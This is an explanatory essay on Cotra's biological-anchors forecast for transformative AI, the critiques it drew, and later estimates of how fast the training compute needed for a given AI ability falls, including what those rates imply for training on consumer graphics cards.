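*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used Carlsmith's work to estimate the compute needed to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra considered a single trained model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it. She estimated the FLOP needed to train it by comparing the training run with several processes that might count as "training" a human mind. She called these comparisons biological anchors.

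The simplest is the lifetime anchor, the computation a brain does between birth and the age of 32. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so with Carlsmith's central figure the total is

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is only three times as much computation as training GPT-3 took. At the 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar that Cotra considered an optimistic price for 2020, it would cost $10 million. A thousand RTX 4090s could do it in under five months at full speed, if the work divided perfectly among them. A small project could therefore afford to train human-level AI if it had a method that learned as efficiently as a child.

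Cotra did not think anyone had such a method, and she raised the figure a great deal. In its summary of her report, Epoch AI puts the lifetime anchor at about 10²⁷ FLOP, with a final median of 10²⁸. She raised it partly because machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because, if so little computation were enough, a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, would have had a good chance of producing transformative AI. Cotra gave this anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

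Cotra had estimated that AI methods were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, later argued that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they provided little information about AI methods in 2020. Alexander passed on his point in *Open Thread 422*.

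### Training a network as big as a brain

Cotra gave 65% of the weight to a calculation that uses the brain only to set the size of the model. She then estimated how much training a neural network of that size would need using 2020 methods.

She expected the model to use about 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time it takes a model to process as much data as a person does in one second. A language model would process three or four words in that time. She chose ten times her central estimate for the brain because artificial networks might be less well designed. Existing networks used between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter to process each input, and she thought a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. These numbers imply 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central estimate was about 3 × 10¹⁴, roughly 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has.

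The training compute then follows from a formula:

Training FLOP = *F* × *H* × 1,700 × *P*⁰·⁸

- ***F*** is the FLOP the model uses per subjective second.
- ***H*** is the "effective horizon length", in subjective seconds: roughly how long the model has to work before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse.
- ***P*** is the number of parameters. The last two factors together give the number of such periods that training needs, which Cotra estimated from theory and from existing models.

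Cotra applied the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumed the model would be between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. She also assumed that an hour of play would be enough to judge how well it was learning. She estimated that training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million, so she was not surprised that nobody had trained one.

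The training estimate for the brain-sized model depends almost entirely on the horizon. A horizon of one second gives 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and a horizon of one year gives 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, about 30 million times more. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

A language model gets feedback on its prediction after every token, so its horizon can be very short. Cotra's example of useful short-horizon work was answering customer-service calls. A call lasts a few minutes, but much of the skill is writing sensible English, which a model can learn one word at a time. She thought short-horizon training could automate more than 5% of valuable work, or at least make it much more efficient.

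Cotra doubted that it would be enough for transformative AI, which would have to pick up new skills about as quickly as people do. The methods of 2020 learned far more slowly. AlphaStar had trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while professional players practise for a few years. Cotra suspected that people learn quickly because evolution had selected for quick learners over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years. It might also take months or years to tell which of two AI models was the better learner.

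But she also saw possible ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward a step that looks sensible without waiting for the final result, much as adults praise children for doing their homework. Long reasoning can also be built from short steps. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat strong players in games that typically last 20 minutes, although its horizon was only about two minutes.

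### The genome and evolution

For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain's speed but set the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. Under this anchor, training would search for a compact design that can learn, as evolution did, but much more efficiently. Feedback on such a design comes slowly, so she used only long horizons. With a horizon of one year, the formula gives about 7 × 10³³ FLOP, not far from the median of 10³³ that Epoch AI reports.

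The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm. Her total was about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Assuming a span of 500 million years, that is several thousand FLOP/s per animal.

The evolution anchor assumes that researchers can search no more efficiently than natural selection did. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calls it very conservative for this reason in *Forecasting transformative AI*. But the anchor may not be an upper limit, because it counts only the computation that happened inside brains. Researchers who repeated evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environment, which could take a great deal more computation.

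The table shows Cotra's medians and weights as Epoch AI reports them. The last column compares each median with the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that xAI used to train Grok 4 in 2025.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight | Multiple of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% | 20 |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, with a horizon of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% | 200,000 |
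| Genome | A brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 2 million |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 60 million |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% | 20 billion |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 200 trillion |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are too low. The weights are her own judgement and are not derived from biology. The medians are for a single training run using 2020 methods, so they leave out the compute used for experiments.

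### Turning FLOP into a date

In 2021 Karnofsky put the cost of such a run at around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. To forecast when somebody could afford it, Cotra made three assumptions:

- **Algorithms.** Better methods halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- **Chip prices.** The price of a given amount of computation halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen about a million-fold.
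- **Spending.** After 2025, the amount developers will spend on one run doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

If the compute required halves every 2.5 years, these trends together make the largest affordable run about 2.5 times more effective each year. If a developer could afford a run worth 10²⁶ FLOP by 2020 standards in 2025, the medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10³⁴ would be 300 million times larger. At this rate, it would become affordable about 22 years later, in 2047. Cotra's full calculation covered all the anchors and a range of values for each. It gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

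The choice of anchor affects the date less than the table might suggest. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only two and a half years. The short-horizon and long-horizon figures differ by a factor of 100,000, but their dates are only 13 years apart. An error in the growth rate matters more because it compounds each year.

Cotra's largest error turned out to be in the rate of algorithmic progress. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Alexander compared her assumptions with Epoch AI's later measurements. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. But she had expected better algorithms to make each FLOP about 30% more effective every year, and Epoch AI estimated 200%, a tripling. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly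 on OpenAI's study of how much less compute it took to match AlexNet at recognising images.

Epoch AI estimates that the total growth is 10.7-fold a year, 3.6-fold from more compute and 3-fold from better algorithms. After five years of 3-fold algorithmic improvement, Grok 4's training run is equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The medium-horizon figure is 300,000 times higher. At 10.7-fold growth a year, training runs would reach it in just over five years, around 2030. This assumes that growth can continue at that pace and that the rate of algorithmic progress measured on existing AI tests also applies to transformative AI.

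In 2022, Cotra brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward to 2040, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten. Alexander supposed that by 2026 she expected it even sooner, but he gave no updated figure.

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's framework in 2023. He took the training requirement mostly from her work and added a feedback loop in which AI gradually takes over parts of AI research and chip design, which speeds up both. His results depend heavily on what he called the effective FLOP gap, the ratio between the computation needed to train an AI that can do the most demanding mental work and the computation needed to train one that can do only the easiest fifth of all mental work. A smaller gap means less time between AI becoming widely useful and AI being able to do all mental work.

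Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, reports a gap of about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do them all. Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. The feedback loop moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model and got about 2030. All these dates still depend on Cotra's estimate of the training requirement, and correcting the growth rate does not confirm that estimate.

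### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was unsound. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), an imaginary dialogue, he pointed out that a brain uses about 20 watts. Nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that computers and brains use energy very differently. He argued that they also use computation very differently, so we can't infer how much an AI will need from how much the brain does unless we also know how efficient the AI's algorithm is compared with the brain's.

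He also expected researchers to find better methods long before anyone could afford Cotra's largest training runs. If current methods would take until the 2050s to produce human-level AI, people would have three decades to discover something else. He therefore thought her median date was too late.

The point about watts shows that matching the brain's use of a resource isn't enough by itself. Cotra had not claimed that it was, since she put most of her weight on estimates of what it would take to train a brain-sized network with existing methods. But she still had to assume that such a network would be about as capable as a brain, and nobody had tested this by training one. The objection applies more strongly to the lifetime and evolution anchors because they take the total amount of computation directly from biology.

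Carl Shulman, one of Yudkowsky's co-authors in 2010, defended the approach in a comment on the essay. He argued that the compute available to AI researchers had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human work on AI had grown by only a few. He concluded that, on most plausible accounts, hardware had contributed more to progress and forecasters should model it carefully. He added that brain comparisons had a fairly good record, since Moravec's dates were some years too early but AI was booming at roughly the level of compute he had predicted.

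Moravec's 1998 estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ operations a second supports this. A computer running at that speed for 32 years would do 10²³ operations, about a third of the number used to train GPT-3. Few other methods available in 1998 would have come so close to the amount of computation at which AI became widely useful. But the match may be partly luck, because Moravec was estimating the computing speed a finished robot would need, not the computation needed to train it, and GPT-3 was not a human-level AI.

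Readers also disputed Yudkowsky's claim that Moravec had predicted human-level AI for 2010. They replied that in his 1988 book Moravec had expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough power before 2010 and a $1,000 computer to have enough by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had advised Cotra, asked which other forecasting method had done better.

Another exchange was about the unit of measurement. Cotra estimated how many FLOP training would need with 2020's methods, then treated each later improvement in methods as reducing that number. A critic objected that an old method may stop improving as compute is added, so that no realistic amount would make it match a new one. Christiano cited a chess experiment that supports both sides. Modern software could have matched the winner of the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing power, a smaller gain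 than two decades of better hardware provided. But no affordable amount of hardware would have brought the 1995 software up to the standard of 2015.

Karnofsky made more modest claims for the anchors in a follow-up post on his blog, Cold Takes, titled "'Biological anchors' is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines". He focused on conclusions that depend on fewer assumptions. He thought AI models would probably reach the size of the human brain within a decade or so, and that even the computation on the evolution anchor would probably become affordable later in the century. If one of the higher anchors is enough, he argued, transformative AI is likely this century whatever the exact figure is.

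Karnofsky thought Cotra's figures were more likely to be too high than too low, because people might program some abilities directly or find a much more efficient way to train. He conceded that the figures could be too low if computing power is not the main obstacle. A developer who could pay for the training run would still need a way for the AI to practise the hardest tasks, such as scientific research, a huge number of times.

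*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* reopened the argument in 2026, arguing that averaging several estimates reduces error only if each has some connection to the truth. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor took place in nematodes, which had little to do with how people became intelligent, and this casts doubt on the method's other estimates. Alexander's defence is that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast. He is right that the nematodes barely affected the forecast date, but this doesn't show that the remaining anchor is correct.

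They also disagree about who forecast better. Alexander accepts that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than 2050, but thinks he was wrong about the reason, because progress has come from scaling up existing methods rather than from a new kind of AI. His critic counts the long reasoning that models have done since 2024 as the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. This reasoning did improve AI in a way Cotra had not modelled, since she measured progress by training compute. But the models that do it are still neural networks of the kind she had in mind.

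### Comparing the anchors with what has happened

In 2022, training Google's PaLM took more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the simple product for the lifetime anchor. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times that figure. No AI has yet had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but this doesn't prove that no existing model could, because new technologies take time to affect the economy.

How much this tells us depends on the brain's speed. Carlsmith's estimates give very different totals for the first 32 years of life:

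| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | Total by age 32 (FLOP) | Grok 4's training compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of his main range) | 10²² | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ (probably enough) | 10²⁴ | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of his main range) | 10²⁶ | 5 times as much |
| 10²¹ (less than a 10% chance of needing more) | 10³⁰ | One two-thousandth |

The largest training runs have therefore used more computation than the lifetime total, even at the top of the range that Carlsmith considered most plausible. This is strong evidence against the idea that current methods would produce human-level AI as soon as they used as much computation as a growing brain.

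Whether developers have passed Cotra's own lifetime figure of 10²⁸ FLOP depends on how much AI methods have improved. Training Grok 4 took only a twentieth of that many FLOP. If better algorithms tripled what each FLOP could achieve every year from 2020, the training run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, or ten times her figure. If they improved by 30% a year, as she expected, it was equivalent to only 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a fifth of her figure.

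None of this rules out a different method that needs 10²⁴ FLOP or less. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, children learn with about that much computation, so at least one such method exists. But a child starts with a brain already shaped by evolution, and the lifetime anchor doesn't count the computation that went into evolving it. To match a child's efficiency, researchers would have to discover an equally good starting point. The anchors don't measure how hard that would be, which is the main question for anyone who hopes to do it with a small project.

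The higher anchors are much harder to test. Even if each FLOP in Grok 4's run achieved as much as 240 FLOPs did in 2020, the run reached only about a thousandth of the short-horizon figure. If human-level AI arrives before anyone uses that much compute, the higher figures will have been more than necessary, but they could still be correct estimates of what would have been enough. To show that one of them is too low, somebody would have to train a suitable model with that much compute and fail to reach human-level AI.

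Some indirect evidence about horizons comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models and measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a skilled person would take. By early 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take people many hours, and Astral Codex Ten takes this to rule out the anchor with a horizon of seconds. That seems to confuse what a finished model can do, which METR measures, with Cotra's horizon, which is how long training has to wait for useful feedback. Much of the models' knowledge comes from predicting one token at a time, so their success at long tasks if anything suggests that short-horizon training can achieve more than Cotra feared. It isn't a clean test, because developers have also trained the models by reinforcement learning on longer problems, where the feedback often comes only at the end.

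## How fast does the computation needed for a given ability fall?

Cotra's forecast date was too late mainly because she underestimated how fast algorithms improve. That rate matters a great deal to small projects, because a team that can't afford today's largest training runs may be able to afford the same result later, once algorithms have improved.

To measure progress in algorithms, researchers pick a level of performance and track the least compute needed to train a model that reaches it. A method that needs half as many operations (FLOP) is twice as efficient. Cheaper chips don't affect this measure, because it is based on the number of operations rather than their cost.

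### Matching AlexNet with less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared newer networks with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Their copy of AlexNet had the correct label among its five guesses for 79.1% of test images. They trained newer networks from published code until each matched that score, then calculated the training computation by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them.

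EfficientNet, a 2019 design, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same performance. It took 22 times fewer passes over the training data, and each pass took half as much arithmetic. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 16 months over seven years. Moore's law corresponds to an 11-fold gain in hardware efficiency over the same period.

Small choices change this result. AlexNet had almost finished learning after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its makers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold gain. The choice of performance target matters more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that the measured pace could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a difficult one, since old methods can reach an easy target just by using more compute. They estimated that the compute required for image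 recognition halves every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction each year, though anything from 4 to 25 months fitted their data.

The dollar cost of reaching a given ability can fall much faster than the computation needed. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute required to reach a harder target on the same pictures had fallen tenfold. Meanwhile, entrants in a public competition cut the cost of reaching that target from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, because they also had cheaper chips and used more of the chips' capacity.

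### Estimates for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, could not retrain old language models the way Hernandez and Brown had retrained image classifiers. They instead collected published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted standard collections of text. They then changed DeepMind's scaling formula so that each parameter and each training token counts for more every year:

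*L* = *A*/(*N* × *g*ᵗ)^α + *B*/(*D* × *h*ᵗ)^β

Here *t* is the number of years since the start, *g* is the factor by which models' use of their parameters improves each year, and *h* is the same factor for their use of text. Training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, so the two factors multiply. If both were 1.5, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 2.25 each year.

Ho and colleagues' best estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which most people round to 3. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient, but the researchers never saw a fall that large in their data and warned against relying on the figure. The compute that developers used grew about a million-fold over the same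 years, so the researchers attributed most of the progress to scale.

Some developers have far better methods than others at any given time, but the formula assumes that their methods are equally good. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same capability, while improvements shared by all developers gave a total gain of only 7.5-fold. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that ignoring such differences could make the 2024 estimate much too high or much too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by one of the estimate's authors, acknowledges that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

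A second Epoch AI team replaced the loss with scores on tests that people care about more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They related the score to training compute like this:

Score = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

The number *k* says how much extra compute helps, and *b* stands for the quality of a model's methods and data. To find *k*, the team used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, models of different sizes share one recipe, so differences in their scores come from compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of

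*e*^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The same numbers imply that a developer who kept GPT-4's methods would have needed about 500 times more compute to reach GPT-5's score.

The estimate of *k* comes from twelve Llama models, and the result depends heavily on which of them are used. When *k* is low, extra compute explains little of the progress, and the rest is attributed to better methods. The second generation alone gives a 4-fold fall per year, and the third alone gives 20-fold. The confidence intervals together run from no improvement to 50-fold, so the estimate of 6-fold is the middle of a very wide range.

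### A contest with the hardware held fixed

These studies compare models that differ in many ways at once. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that the programmer Keller Jordan started in 2024, comes closer to a controlled experiment. Contestants train a small language model until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28, and they all use eight data-centre chips of the same type. The starting program took 45 minutes in May 2024. A year later the record was just under three minutes, a 15-fold improvement.

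Contestants could not win by buying more hardware, finding better text or copying a larger model. But the contest measures time, so part of the gain came from using the chips more fully and from less precise arithmetic. The starting program was also an old design, and contestants quickly added improvements that larger developers already knew about. The fifteen-fold gain therefore overestimates what a year of new research achieves.

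The contest has still produced something new. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) reports that Muon, a rule for adjusting a network's parameters, became known through the contest and by August 2025 was starting to displace the usual method. People working on tiny models can evidently make discoveries that large developers want.

### Catching up with a model that already exists

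The usual estimate remained a three-fold fall per year until December 2025, when Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) published a much higher one in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given level of ability falls once somebody has reached that level. How much further the leaders could get with the same compute is a separate question, and it is harder to answer because it requires guessing how old methods would have performed at a scale nobody tried.

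Catching up should be faster because followers know that the goal is possible, often know roughly how the leader got there, and can train on text from the leader's model.

Scher took 13 levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each level, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median, and almost 60-fold a year in an average weighted toward levels with more data. The 60-fold rate is equivalent to halving every two months.

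A commenter on the post thought the method unreliable because its results varied so widely and seemed to depend on choices that shouldn't matter much. The results for single levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The 30,000-fold trend line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a lot of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less about a week later, which is too soon for better algorithms to explain the difference. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and one other suspect model, the average dropped to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold.

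Scher and his critic disagreed less than it first seemed. Scher's overall guess was that the computation needed for a given ability falls 20-fold a year, and he gave an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. He predicted that within a year somebody would match a September 2025 DeepSeek model with a twentieth of its training compute, while his critic predicted it would take about a thirteenth.

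Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on tests. But it writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the extra tokens make it more expensive to use than the older model, which offsets some of the saving in training.

| Study | Ability | Years | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
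|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Recognising images | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Recognising images | To 2022 | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 38 tests combined | To 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Ten tests averaged | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
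| Epoch AI's best guess | General | Recent years | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The estimates rise partly because later ones cover more. The 2024 figure leaves out everything developers do after a model's first training on text, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Developers have also had more opportunity to train later models for the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

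A study that Scher cites found that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, or about 3-fold after removing the effects of cheaper chips and competition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this 3-fold figure with the 2024 estimate and a guess of 4-fold by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, and the three look very similar. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the match between the training and price figures as agreement. But the match may be a coincidence, because the price depends on the compute needed to run a model, which a developer can reduce by using more compute to train a smaller model.

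### Better data and copied answers

Better algorithms, in the ordinary sense, explain only part of these gains. In these measurements, "algorithms" covers any saving in compute, including savings from better training text. Millidge argues that most of the progress came this way, as developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and to text generated by other models. Developers pay heavily for data. Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion, according to Epoch AI.

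In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the two causes by experiment. They compared model designs ranging from GPT-2 to the recent OLMo-2. They also compared training datasets ranging from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens to UltraFineWeb, a far larger 2025 collection whose makers trained a program to pick out useful pages. They write that a naive reading of their result is that most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering. This would be fairly good news for small projects, since UltraFineWeb is public.

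Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, saves even more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, a 33-fold improvement in efficiency by the usual measure.

A project that had to train both the teacher and the student would have used 103% of the original compute. The 33-fold reduction requires access to a teacher that another developer has already trained, and the teacher's owner can cut off that access. Distillation can therefore help a small project catch up, but as Epoch AI points out, it doesn't give the leaders a way to reach new abilities with the compute they already have.

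For this reason Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main calculation. Scher thinks they should have included them, because existing models will normally be available to help train the next ones. He is right if the question is how soon others can match a known ability. But a small project trying to reach an ability first would have no teacher model to distill from, so the saving from distillation shouldn't count when judging whether it could succeed. The exclusion is hard to apply because developers rarely reveal which of their models were distilled, and Ho and colleagues got similar results when they put the models known to be distilled back in.

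### Savings that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for improvements that could account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency over a decade. They trained small Transformers, removing one modern feature at a time to see how much more compute the model then needed. Most features cut compute by less than half. Multiplying the separate reductions gave a 21.7-fold reduction, but the features' effects overlapped, and together they cut compute only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the team could explain less than a 100-fold gain on small training runs.

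The missing gains appeared in experiments that varied the size of the runs and compared Transformers with LSTMs, the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage grows with compute because its error falls more steeply than the LSTM's.

Extending these curves to the larger runs of 2023, at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs:

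- **Replacing LSTMs with Transformers** accounts for 352-fold.
- **Balancing model size and text as DeepMind recommended in 2022** accounts for another 3.7-fold.
- **All the other improvements they included** account for 2.6-fold.

On a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total efficiency gain might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years. Large developers therefore gained far more from the same discoveries than small ones did. The yearly rate also depends on which older model is used for comparison. The efficiency advantage of newer mixture-of-experts Transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as developers train larger models. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers is twofold at every size, so it does not grow from year to year.

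Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 depend on the curves staying straight over another five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues admit that LSTMs might do better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them for large runs. Their study also stops in 2023. Since then, abilities have sometimes improved quickly without much growth in training compute, which Epoch AI thinks is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

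*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme example to show what follows if gains from better algorithms depend on scale. In the example, a model's capability equals its training compute *T* multiplied by the quality of its algorithms *A*, but any *A* above *T* is wasted. A developer with *T* = 100 can therefore reach a capability of at most 100 × 100 = 10,000 without more compute. Real progress is probably less rigid. The paper also suggests that researchers with a fixed supply of compute might learn to make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

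### What the rates would mean for one gaming card

One RTX 4090 at full speed would need about 7,600 years to repeat GPT-4's training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If hardware never improved but the compute requirement fell by a factor of *r* each year, the card could train an equally capable model in one year after ln(7,600)/ln(*r*) years. The table counts those years from GPT-4's release in March 2023. A hundred cards, which would have cost about $160,000 at launch, would reach that point sooner.

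| Yearly fall in compute | Wait for one card | Date for one card | Wait for 100 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8.1 years | 2031 | 3.9 years |
| 6-fold | 5.0 years | 2028 | 2.4 years |
| 16-fold | 3.2 years | Mid-2026 | 1.6 years |
| 60-fold | 2.2 years | Mid-2025 | 1.1 years |

The dates in the last two rows have passed, but Scher's own data point to a slower rate at GPT-4's level. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index he used. For models that score at least 20, his fitted line shows the computation needed falling 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025, or about 150-fold in total. One card would still need about 50 years for the run. If the computation needed kept falling 8.6-fold a year, that time would drop to about one year around May 2027.

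Even then, "as good as GPT-4" would mean as good on the tests. LG's EXAONE 4.0, one of the models on Scher's lines, has 1.2 billion parameters and scores above GPT-4. It would be surprising if a model this small knew as much as GPT-4 or were as useful for most work. The commenter who had criticised the method could not explain EXAONE's score either.

The calculation also covers only the final training run and leaves out memory limits. By Gholami and colleagues' rule, the card can train a model of at most about 4 billion parameters, so someone would have to fit GPT-4's abilities into a model that size. If useful gains mostly appear in large runs, a rate measured on those runs will overstate the gains for a small one.

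None of these rates can continue indefinitely. At 60-fold a year, one card could repeat GPT-4's training in about five minutes by March 2028, five years after the model's release. There are more specific reasons to expect a slowdown as well:

- **The big gains were rare.** Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they reconstructed, measured in logarithms, to just two changes. Nobody can say when the next change of that size will come.
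- **Growing compute may have driven the savings.** If so, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow progress in algorithms too. It would also make new methods harder to find, because some look unimpressive until somebody tries them in a large run.
- **Research effort grew quickly.** Hernandez and Brown note that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they thought this was probably important for keeping up the pace. In other fields, each further improvement has taken more and more researchers.

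AI systems that do research might offset the last of these. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues wrote that they had no compelling evidence that modern methods could make an extremely small model match a much larger one. For planning, a 3- to 10-fold yearly fall in the computation needed seems more defensible than a 60-fold one, at least for abilities that a small team can't copy from an existing model.

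### Wider access and a moving frontier

Better algorithms help everyone who trains models, including the largest developers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects. More people can afford to train a model with a given ability (the access effect), and everyone can get more ability from the compute they already have (the performance effect).

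Suppose a new ability would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, and better methods cut the computation needed tenfold each year. Three developers can use 10²⁷, 10²⁵ and 10²³ FLOP per run, and these amounts stay fixed. The largest developer gets the ability after one year, the second after three and the smallest after five. By then, the largest developer's run does as much as 10³² FLOP would with today's methods. That is 10,000 times as much as the smallest developer's run, the same ratio as at the start.

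Large developers therefore tend to discover new abilities, including dangerous ones, before small developers can reproduce them. The order could change if a small group found a much better method and kept it to itself, or if the largest developers stopped making progress while others continued. But if new methods improve larger training runs more, efficiency gains will widen the gap between large and small developers.

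The access effect still matters to governments that hope to control dangerous AI by monitoring large groups of chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites rates from 3- to 60-fold a year for the fall in computation needed for a given ability. It warns that monitoring would probably stop working if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Most people get access to a new ability by downloading an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, rather than by training a model themselves. In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. A year later, it put the average lag at about three months on its combined index of test scores. Secret methods spread more slowly than published parameters, and *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* concludes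 that these methods account for a meaningful part of the gains in efficiency.

The lag is longer for models that fit on one consumer card. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the leading models with the best open-weight models that run on an RTX 5090, a newer gaming card with 32 GB of memory, and found that the open-weight models trailed by roughly 6 to 12 months on several tests. Small models may do less well in everyday use than their test scores suggest, so the practical lag could be longer.

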